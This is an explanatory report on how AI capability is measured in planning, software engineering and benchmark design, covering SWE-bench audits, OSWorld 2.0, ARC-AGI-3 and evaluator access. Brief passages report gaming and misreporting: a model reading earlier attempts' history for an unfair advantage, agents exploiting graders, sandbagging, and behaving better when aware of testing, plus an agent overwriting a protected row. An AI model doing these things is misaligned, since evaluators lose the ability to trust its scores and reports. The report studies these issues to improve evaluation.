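# Measuring AI capability in planning, software engineering and vulnerability discovery

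## What a capability evaluation consists of

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. An evaluator gives the system a task, leaves it to work without help, and applies a fixed procedure to decide whether it succeeded. Developers run these tests while they build a model, and customers use the results to choose between products. Developers and governments also use the results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which is a predefined level of ability that triggers extra safeguards. Tests of planning, software engineering and finding security flaws are particularly important to those judgements, because a system strong in all three could run long technical projects, including attacks on computer networks, with little human involvement.

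Modern tests of coding ability began with short programming exercises. HumanEval, which OpenAI introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is a set of hand-written problems that each ask the model to write one small function from a description. An answer counts as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, which call the function with known inputs and check the results. *Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024) reports that OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems and the older GPT-3 almost none. The model wrote each answer in one go and could not run its code. Later tests turned to agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop, so they can act, see the result and act again. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes two of these tests. In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair reported faults in real Python projects, and Terminal-Bench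 includes jobs such as building the core of the Linux operating system from its source code. By 2026 the tasks had grown to many hours of skilled human work. In May of that year METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, warned in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its suite could no longer reliably measure systems beyond the 16-hour mark.

### The parts, followed through one task

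In a worked example from Anthropic's guide, an agent has to fix a fault in a program's login code that lets people in when they leave the password field empty.

The model is a program that takes in text and produces text, and it cannot open a file on its own. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around it. The scaffold gives the model the instruction and a list of tools, in this case for reading files, editing files and running tests. When the model's output contains a request to read a file in the login folder, the scaffold reads the file and adds the contents to the model's input, and the model produces its next request. This repeats until the model indicates that it has finished or uses up its token budget, which is the amount of text it may read and write during one attempt, counted in word fragments called tokens. As Anthropic points out, a test of "an agent" always measures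 the model and scaffold together.

The environment is everything the agent can inspect and change, which here means a copy of the program's code and the machine it runs on. Evaluators normally use a sandbox, an isolated machine from which the agent should not be able to affect other systems. They also normally start every attempt from a clean copy, so that the agent can't use anything left over from earlier attempts. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts.

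The task consists of the instruction, the starting state of the environment and the conditions for success. The grader is the procedure that decides whether the attempt met those conditions. For the login fault, the grading relies mainly on two test programs. One submits an empty password and the other a null value, meaning no value at all, and each passes only if the login code refuses entry. To show the range of possible graders, Anthropic adds code-analysis tools, a check that the security log contains a blocked login, and a second language model that rates the quality of the code against a written rubric. Most real coding evaluations use only the tests and a rubric. Test programs are cheap and repeatable, but they can reject a correct answer that comes in an unexpected form. A model used as a grader is better suited to free-form work, but its ratings vary from run to run and evaluators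 have to check a sample of them against human judgement.

Suppose the agent reads the login code, adds a condition that rejects empty passwords, runs the project's existing tests and stops. The grader then runs its two programs. The first passes, but the second fails because the new condition does not cover the null value. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the evaluator records a fail; a partial-credit rule would give the agent some credit for repairing half of the fault. The evaluator also keeps the transcript, a complete record of the agent's outputs and tool calls, and notes the model version and settings. The evaluator then repeats the trial. If the agent covers both cases in four out of six trials, its success rate on this task is 67%. The published score is usually the average of these rates over a task suite, a fixed set of tasks run under the same rules.

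A full evaluation takes a fair amount of work. METR first tries out scaffolds on a small set of development tasks, then does six independent runs of each task in a separate, larger suite, for about 1,000 runs in all. Software and staff flag runs in which the agent may have exploited the grader, and several people review the flagged runs. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

### Why a success shows more than a failure

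A pass on the login task shows that the agent can repair a fault of this kind, at least once and under these conditions. A fail has many possible causes, and lack of ability is only one. The scaffold may lack a tool the task requires, or the token budget may run out. The model may refuse a harmless security task because of its safeguards. The company that hosts the model may also be running a degraded copy. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to check for this in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

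Errors in tasks and grading, along with the choice of scaffold, can greatly change a score. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of 2025, at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce the computations behind published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so their results could not be reproduced exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. In several METR tasks, the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only higher scores, which penalised models for following the instructions. Based on such cases, Anthropic suggests as a rule of thumb that if a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is most likely broken.

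Evaluators spend effort on elicitation, which means choosing prompts, tools and budgets that let a model perform as well as it can. A low score is best read as a lower bound on ability.

A pass is strong evidence of capability only after someone has ruled out guessing, lenient grading and cheating, usually by reading transcripts. A blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time. Grading is lenient when there are too few tests to catch wrong programs. HumanEval averages only 7.7 test cases per problem, according to *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models* (2024). When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to the same problems, first-attempt success rates fell by up to 19.3%, and success rates with a hundred attempts per model fell by up to 28.9%. Agents can also cheat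 by exploiting the test environment or breaking the rules to raise their score.

### Capability, propensity and knowledge

Evaluators distinguish between capability, which is what a system can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) uses propensity to mean a system's likely behaviour, for instance whether it would take catastrophic actions in practice rather than whether it theoretically could. An agent that can repair the login fault could probably exploit it too. Whether it would do so unasked if it found the fault during another job is a question of propensity.

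Capability and propensity tests call for different conditions. In a capability test, the evaluator may use the best prompt and tools available, because the aim is to find out what the model can do. In a propensity test, doing so would spoil the result, because the aim is to learn how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Propensity is also harder to measure. According to METR, current systems are typically aware of being tested and behave better when they are. METR is considering highly realistic simulations as a remedy but does not yet know whether they are feasible. Capability tests can have a similar problem, since a model could underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging.

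Capability evaluations also differ in whether they test knowledge or action. DualChem, a set of 600 expert-written chemistry questions described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, tests knowledge. The model answers, and the evaluator judges the answer. A knowledge test about the login fault might show the model twenty lines of code and ask which of them is wrong. In the action test described above, the agent has to find the right file among many, change it without breaking anything else, and detect whether its first attempt has failed. Errors accumulate over these steps, so a model with all the necessary knowledge can still fail.

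The evidence also differs in a test of action, where the grader should check the state of the environment and disregard the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

### Three properties of a good measurement

The first is validity, meaning that the test measures the ability it is meant to measure. For example, school mathematics competitions that forbid calculators use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a high score on them is poor evidence that a model can calculate with large numbers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which gives this example, reports a review of 445 published tests of language models by 29 experts. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the test measured what it was claimed to measure,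 and fewer than one in ten of the tests used complete real-world tasks. The sample ends in 2024 and covers mostly question-and-answer tests, so it is weak evidence about the agent evaluations of 2026.

Reliability means that a test gives the same result when repeated. If an agent's true success rate on the login task is 50%, six trials will produce between one and five successes about 97% of the time, so a single task with few trials is nearly worthless as a measurement. With 100 such tasks and six trials each, the standard error falls to about two percentage points. This assumes that trials are independent, which would not hold if they shared a fault, such as a machine with too little memory. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

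Finally, a measurement should stay comparable across years. A score of 60% in 2026 shows progress over 40% in 2024 only if the tasks, the grader and the rules are the same. This property is in tension with the other two. A test that never changes eventually saturates, meaning that models solve so much of it that it no longer distinguishes between them. Its questions may also end up in training data. A new test avoids both problems, but its scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it numbered the versions and kept displaying the older results as a separate series. The International Network offers a partial rule for comparing models: the scoring should always stay the same, but prompts and settings may differ when the goal is to find each model's best performance.

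### Who runs the tests, and with what access

The companies that build new models do most of the testing themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a process in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, while outside assessors confirm or supplement their work. Internal teams have by far the best access. They can test unfinished versions, switch safeguards off and search the training data for leaked test questions. However, they have a conflict of interest because they work for the company that wants to sell the model.

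Groups at the other end use a model much as any paying customer does. Most academic researchers work this way, as does Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs published tests and compares models over time. These groups can choose any tasks and publish freely, but they usually see a model only after its release, with its safeguards in place.

METR has worked at several points along this range, testing public models and arranging access to unreleased ones. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team close to an employee's access. Six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic cannot block what METR publishes. It may ask METR to remove narrow categories of information,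 such as customer data, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which brings in METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Depending on the assignment, these groups may see source code, training data and unreleased versions of models, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assignments are very narrow, that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal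 messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that it expects to deepen them. The objection matters less for capability scores than for the rest of the programme, which mainly concerns alignment, safeguards and monitoring. To measure a capability, an outsider chiefly needs the strongest version of the model with its refusals turned off, a large token budget and full transcripts.

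Government institutes depend largely on developers' cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary arrangements, in some cases before release. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center's draft guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draws on evaluations of leading models that it ran with US companies. The government has since renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press story in América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The story also reported that the center abruptly stopped publishing its reports on individual models,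 and that in August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models that month but, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, did not release it to the public.

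## Testing planning over many steps

A task needs planning when its steps depend on one another and a mistake in one may not show until much later. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes a test of work on a real desktop computer, in which one task is to file a travel expense claim. To complete the form properly, the agent has to read the company's guide for the account codes, find receipts in an email inbox, match them with charges on a bank's website, and copy an employee's details from an earlier report. Feedback is delayed, because the agent can submit a claim with wrong details and see no sign of an error. The agent is also limited to 500 steps. While it is working, a new email can arrive that changes what the claim should contain, so that it has to correct work it had already finished. HumanEval tasks, which each involve writing a single short function, have none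 of these difficulties.

### How errors accumulate

The simplest model of a long task is a chain of *n* steps. Each step succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then *pⁿ*. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. To have a 50% chance of finishing 32 steps, it needs a success rate of about 97.9% per step, and for 64 steps about 98.9%. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of task an agent can complete at the same success rate, so a small gain in reliability per step can produce a large gain on long tasks.

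This model doesn't hold when an agent can recover from errors. Suppose an agent gets only 80% of its steps right, but notices each failure and can try each step up to three times. The chance that it fails all three tries is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so each step succeeds 99.2% of the time and the agent finishes 100 steps about 45% of the time. Without retries, its chance would be about two in ten billion. The retries add roughly a quarter more actions.

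The calculation assumes that the agent notices its mistakes and can undo them, but agents do little of either on office work. XLANG Lab categorized what five models did on OSWorld 2.0 and found that recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of each model's effort.

The assumption that all steps are equally hard is also false. Of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that a skilled person should finish in under half an hour, 44.4% were hard for agents, meaning the models' average score was below 0.3 out of 1. On one travel-booking site, a pop-up keeps moving across the page. The agent works from screenshots, so by the time it clicks the close button, the button has moved. An agent may do everything else in such a task correctly and still fail at that one step every time.

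### Formal problems checked by a program

The oldest tests of planning use small artificial worlds with exact rules. In Blocksworld, a robot hand moves one block at a time. If block C sits on block A and the goal is to have A on B, a correct plan is to lift C off A, put C on the table, pick up A and place it on B. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the hand can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes to the state. For example, the hand can't pick up A while C is on top of it. A checking program simulates the plan action by action, rejects it if any precondition fails, and tests whether the final state meets the goal. The program accepts any valid plan, so grading requires neither a reference answer nor a judge.

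PlanBench is a widely used collection of such problems, but its Blocksworld tasks have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, updated 2026) tested models without tools on 360 new, harder tasks across eight artificial worlds, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model of 2026, solved 245. The best classical planner, a search program built for such problems, solved 234 with 30 minutes per task on modest hardware. The models did better in some worlds than in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, solved all 45 tasks in one world but only 16 of 45 in another, where a classical planner solved 34.

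GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps. Under the chain model, an agent with a 99% success rate per step would complete such a plan about three times in a hundred million. Either GPT-5's error rate on these repetitive steps was far below 1%, or it caught mistakes in its reasoning before answering.

### Itineraries, customers and a small business

Real plans have to satisfy many conditions at once, and people rarely write those conditions in a formal language. TravelPlanner, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether an agent can plan a holiday under such conditions. A typical request is for a three-day trip for one person on a fixed budget. The agent searches databases of flights, hotels, restaurants and sights, then writes a day-by-day plan. The conditions interact, since an expensive flight leaves less money for the hotel. A plan passes only if it meets every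 condition, including some the traveller never states, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice. GPT-4 produced a passing plan for 0.6% of requests.

In tau-bench, also from 2024, the agent works in customer service. It has tools for reading and changing a company's database, a written policy that it must follow, and a customer played by another language model. The customer might ask to change a cheap airline ticket when the policy forbids changes to such tickets. The agent has to get the details over several messages, check the booking, and refuse the change even if the customer insists. The grader compares the final database with the correct one. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and its success rate was lower still when it had to succeed on every one of several attempts at the same task.

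Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs released in 2025, tests whether an agent can run a simulated vending-machine business for months. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It orders stock from suppliers by email, sets prices and collects the takings. Deliveries take days, so a bad order costs money long after the agent placed it. The score is the value of the business at the end of the run and has no fixed maximum, which makes the test harder to saturate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most of its runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed. In some of these, the agent acted as though an order had arrived when it had not, and then never recovered. The collapses did not coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so lack of memory was probably not the main cause.

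Developers have since replaced all the models behind these scores, which are now useful mainly as history.

### Office work and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Tasks in the original OSWorld took about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a corrected version of that original test. For the new version, XLANG Lab built 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, so that it could control their contents and inspect their final state. Some tasks also include a simulated user who answers questions, but agents have to recognise when they need to ask.

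Each task has 27 checkpoints on average, which the evaluators use to calculate two scores. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes an agent system tested on OSWorld 2.0, defines both. The binary score counts only tasks on which the agent earns full marks, and the partial score is the average mark over all tasks. If an agent meets 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on an expense claim, it gets 96% for that task in the partial score and zero in the binary score.

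In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result on both measures, with 20.6% of tasks completed in full and a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, has a partial score of 72.6%. The fairer comparison is with Opus 4.8's partial score, and it holds only if the step limits and tools were the same. The system in *LongHorizon-Harness*, for instance, could type commands directly into the computer, whereas most of the official results come from agents that worked only through the screen.

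Partial credit can hide differences that matter in practice. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial scores, 49.5% and 48.9%, but Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13.0%. An expense claim with the wrong amount is of little use to someone who needs a finished one. Completion rates have the opposite weakness, because a near miss counts the same as no attempt. Every model that XLANG Lab plotted had a completion rate of zero on tasks that take people more than 163 minutes. Only partial scores can distinguish between models on those tasks, so evaluators need both measures.

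### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. The agent is not told the goal. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the aim as measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar surroundings. In the game tu93, the player moves through a maze with guards and moving patrols, but the agent has to discover this by acting and watching what changes. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways. According to *Schema* (2026), which presents an agent built for such games, 25 of the games are public. The organisers use another 55 for their own tests and keep the last 55 for competitions, so that developers can't train on them.

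The evaluator scores each completed level by dividing the human number of actions by the agent's number and squaring the result, so an agent that takes ten times as many actions as a person scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight in the game's score. Suppose a game has three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3. An agent matches the human count on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and never completes level 3. It earns 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 points out of 6, or 25%. An agent that takes fewer actions than the human can score up to 115% on a level, but its score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed, which is 50% in this example.

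At launch, every model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* put the best score at 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and ARC Prize later revised the top figure to 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Progress was slow at first. Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out three months after GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

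These scores come from the Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward its own notes. With a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, Astra scored 99.9%. However, the scoring rule has become more lenient. At launch, ARC Prize compared models with the second-best of ten first-time players and gave no bonus for beating that standard. By September, it was using the median player among those who had completed the level. The March and September scores may therefore not be exactly comparable, although this change could explain only a small part of the rise from 0.5% to 62.7%.

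ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected agents to keep needing more actions than people even after they could solve the games. The finding suggests that the low early scores came more from difficulty discovering the rules than from difficulty carrying out a plan.

### Finding the step that failed

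*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding where long runs go wrong. The method places checkpoints along a task and credits each one only when the transcript contains evidence that the agent reached it. The main experiment is meant to test whether an agent can hold on to information. The agent has to find a value on one of several network services, carry out 2, 8 or 20 further actions, and then use the value again.

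Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 5 of 15 runs and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 15. In nine of its ten failed runs, Flash never saw the value, so forgetting it can't explain those failures. Judging from the transcripts, the reason was probably that the agent kept trying to log in to a remote-access service when it should have been looking through the web services.

To test this explanation, the researchers ran the same task instances with two different messages. One was a hint identifying which services were websites and which was for remote access. The other was the same length but contained nothing useful. Across 87 matched pairs, the agent found the value in 95.4% of runs with the hint and 65.5% of runs without it. In 29 of the 32 pairs where the outcomes differed, only the run with the hint found the value. Almost all the runs that found the value went on to finish the task. This is strong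 evidence about the cause, because only the content of the message differed within each pair and the researchers had decided on the analysis in advance.

When they repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint made the agent less likely to find the value, and finding it no longer reliably led to success. A diagnosis of one model may therefore be wrong even for its successor in the same product line.

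XLANG Lab used a similar idea on OSWorld 2.0. It labelled each run by whether the agent handled a particular difficulty, failed because of it, or never reached it. The agents were weakest when they had to infer unstated facts, keep track of many items, reconcile conflicting sources or respond to changes during the task. In one purchasing task, new chat messages change the budget and the choice of supplier while the agent is working. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals. Since XLANG Lab did not test its explanations with matched hints, its findings are better evidence of where agents fail than of why they fail.

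### Planning or matching familiar patterns

For several years, many researchers argued that language models can't plan and only imitate plans from their training text. One way to test this is to replace every name in a problem, such as "stack" or "table", with a random string. The rules and the correct plans stay the same, so a classical planner performs exactly as before. A model that works from the stated rules should do about as well as before, while one that relies on familiar words should do worse.

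In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the terms that describe a Blocksworld problem. The success rate of the model they tested fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with complete renaming. The model never refused to answer, but more of its plans contained malformed or impossible actions. But the researchers limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, which left little room to work through an unfamiliar notation.

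Corrêa and colleagues allowed far more reasoning and found a smaller effect in the strongest model. Every model solved fewer tasks when all the names were scrambled. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 245 to 231, sometimes using as many as 65,536 tokens of reasoning. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to none.

A model may still recognise a problem's structure when the names are scrambled. Gemini's reasoning showed that it regularly identified four of the eight worlds from their rules alone, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but never identified the other four. Scrambling lowered its total by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the worlds it recognised and from 141 to 134 in those it didn't. If its success depended on recalling known problems, the drop should have been larger in the worlds it didn't recognise. This is good evidence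 that the model can plan from rules it has just read, at least in small, precisely defined worlds.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports a less favourable result. Four models failed most problems of only 2 to 30 actions, and their most common error was to ignore preconditions. Agents that could have inspected the state of the world often did not, and they rarely recognised that a problem was impossible. Elaborate prompting raised the cost by up to 20 to 30 times without improving average success. Performance depended mainly on the underlying model, which fits the wide gap between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two studies are therefore compatible. Some current models plan poorly even on short problems, and a claim about "language models" in general is too broad to settle.

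*DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose preview version had scored 0.37% on the official test, cleared every level of all five. The text versions were not exact copies, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial. Clearing a level is also easier than clearing it efficiently. Even so, the result suggests that much of the model's difficulty was in reading the grid.

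Other alterations have lowered scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and Ning says one would expect this pattern if the company had trained the model on similar games. The Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used.

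## Testing software engineering

Software is easier to grade than an expense claim or a travel plan, because a grader can run the program and check what it does. When programmers fix a bug, they usually write a small test that fails if the bug comes back, and they keep the test with the code. Public software projects have accumulated many thousands of bug reports, fixes and tests, and the tasks in the best-known evaluations of programming agents come from these records.

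### How SWE-bench makes a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) drew on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Each project has a repository that holds its code and the history of every change. A user who finds a fault reports it in a written issue. A programmer with a repair proposes the changes in a pull request. The project's maintainers, who are responsible for its code, review the request and decide whether to merge it into the main version.

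The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. For each one, they restored the code to its state just before the fix, added the new tests, and ran them before and after applying the fix. They kept a task only if at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it. They also dropped tasks whose software would not install or run, which left 2,294.

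The agent gets the text of the issue and the restored code, but never sees the tests or the original repair. Its answer is a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. The pass-to-pass tests passed on the old code and must still pass, to check that the patch hasn't broken something else. The agent solves the task only if every test in both sets passes.

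OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a sound task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that kernS, a function that turns text into a formula, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". According to the error message, the program had used a variable before giving it a value. An agent might run the user's example to reproduce the crash, then find the route through the function that skips the line where the variable gets its value. It could then fix the bug by setting the value earlier or moving the line that uses it.

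The hidden test calls kernS with the same text and checks that the result equals the formula 2x/(x−1). The test crashes on the old code. It passes with either of the two repairs because it checks only the result. A patch that only suppressed the error message would fail, since the function would return no formula. The pass-to-pass tests, of which a typical task has about 51, check that SymPy still handles the inputs it handled before.

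The original repairs in SWE-bench changed 33 lines on average, in projects averaging 438,000 lines, so much of the work is finding the code to change.

### From 2% to 81%

The best model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It had no tools. Jimenez and colleagues put files chosen by a keyword search into its input, and it had to write the whole patch in a single response. At one of the settings they tried, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. When they supplied the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.8%.

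By August 2024 the best agents were solving 20% of the tasks, and OpenAI had begun to suspect that many of the remaining failures were caused by flaws in the tasks themselves. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user asks why a setting called "copy" has no effect. The hidden test requires the program to show a warning with one exact wording. The maintainers chose that wording in a discussion the agent can't see, so even an agent that understood the problem perfectly would almost certainly fail.

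OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers judged each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them raised a serious objection. At least one developer found the issue too vague in 38.3% of tasks and the tests unfair in 61.1%. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, against 16% on the original. Some of the increase came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the developers had removed impossible tasks and kept hard ones.

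Most of the 500 tasks are short. The developers estimated that a programmer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of them and more than an hour for only 45.

SWE-bench Verified became the standard programming test in announcements of new models. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Small differences between companies' scores meant little, partly because the companies did not all run the same tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, and Epoch uses 484, because some tasks did not run reliably on their machines. An agent that solves 358 of 477 tasks scores 75%, but it would score 71.6% if the 23 omitted tasks counted as failures.

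### Why OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the audit behind the decision. The audit covered the 138 problems that o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

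In 49 of these, the tests were too strict because they enforced details of the original repair that weren't in the issue. One example is from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for a diagram-drawing feature to take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden test file begins by importing a function named get_annotation. That name isn't in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before the first check runs.

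In another 26 problems, the tests covered features that the task had not asked for. For example, the original fix for one SymPy task resolved three issues, but the description given to the agent covers only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The last seven problems had other flaws.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, which would be expected to include a disproportionate share of the flawed ones. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full set, which is still higher than Epoch AI's estimated error rate of 5% to 10%. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on the fact that maintainers had merged every original repair. But a merge only shows that the repair was good, not that the issue describes everything the tests require.

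An agent that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best score was already 80.9%, so there was little room for legitimate improvement. Above 83.6%, an agent could gain mainly by guessing or remembering the hidden requirements.

OpenAI also found evidence of memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new setting named exactly edit_only, but the task doesn't give that name. In its reasoning, the model mentioned that Django had added a setting with that name in about version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, over 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their repairs. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one description and its repair when given only the task's identification number. This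 is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems in training, but it doesn't establish how much memorization raised their scores.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes how Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, tried to avoid the known weaknesses. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The researchers excluded small edits, and the original repairs average 107 lines across four files. People rewrote each issue, added a list of requirements and, where necessary, gave the function names that the tests expect. This should have prevented failures like the one in the pylint task.

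To keep the tasks out of training data, the researchers used two kinds of repositories. Some have copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. The researchers expected developers of commercial models to avoid such code for legal reasons. The others are private repositories belonging to startups that sold Scale access to them. The tasks form a public set of 731, a set of 858 that Scale keeps secret for later comparison, and a commercial set of 276 from the startups.

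GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks but only 15.7% of the commercial ones. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best commercial score, 17.8%. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of navigating company code. A model that had memorized the public code could show the same gap, and the two scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public set of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise may come from changes in how evaluators ran the test. Scale Labs' web page for the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro*, also puts the early leaders at around 23%, but Deng and colleagues report 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025.

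OpenAI published its audit of the public set in July 2026. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code for the flagged tasks several times, and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the set). In a second review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the set was broken and retracted its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since nobody gave the unflagged tasks the same scrutiny.

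Many of the flaws had also appeared in the earlier audit, including tests that were too strict and instructions that omitted details the tests required. Some instructions misled the agent. Other tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. Weak tests were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review.

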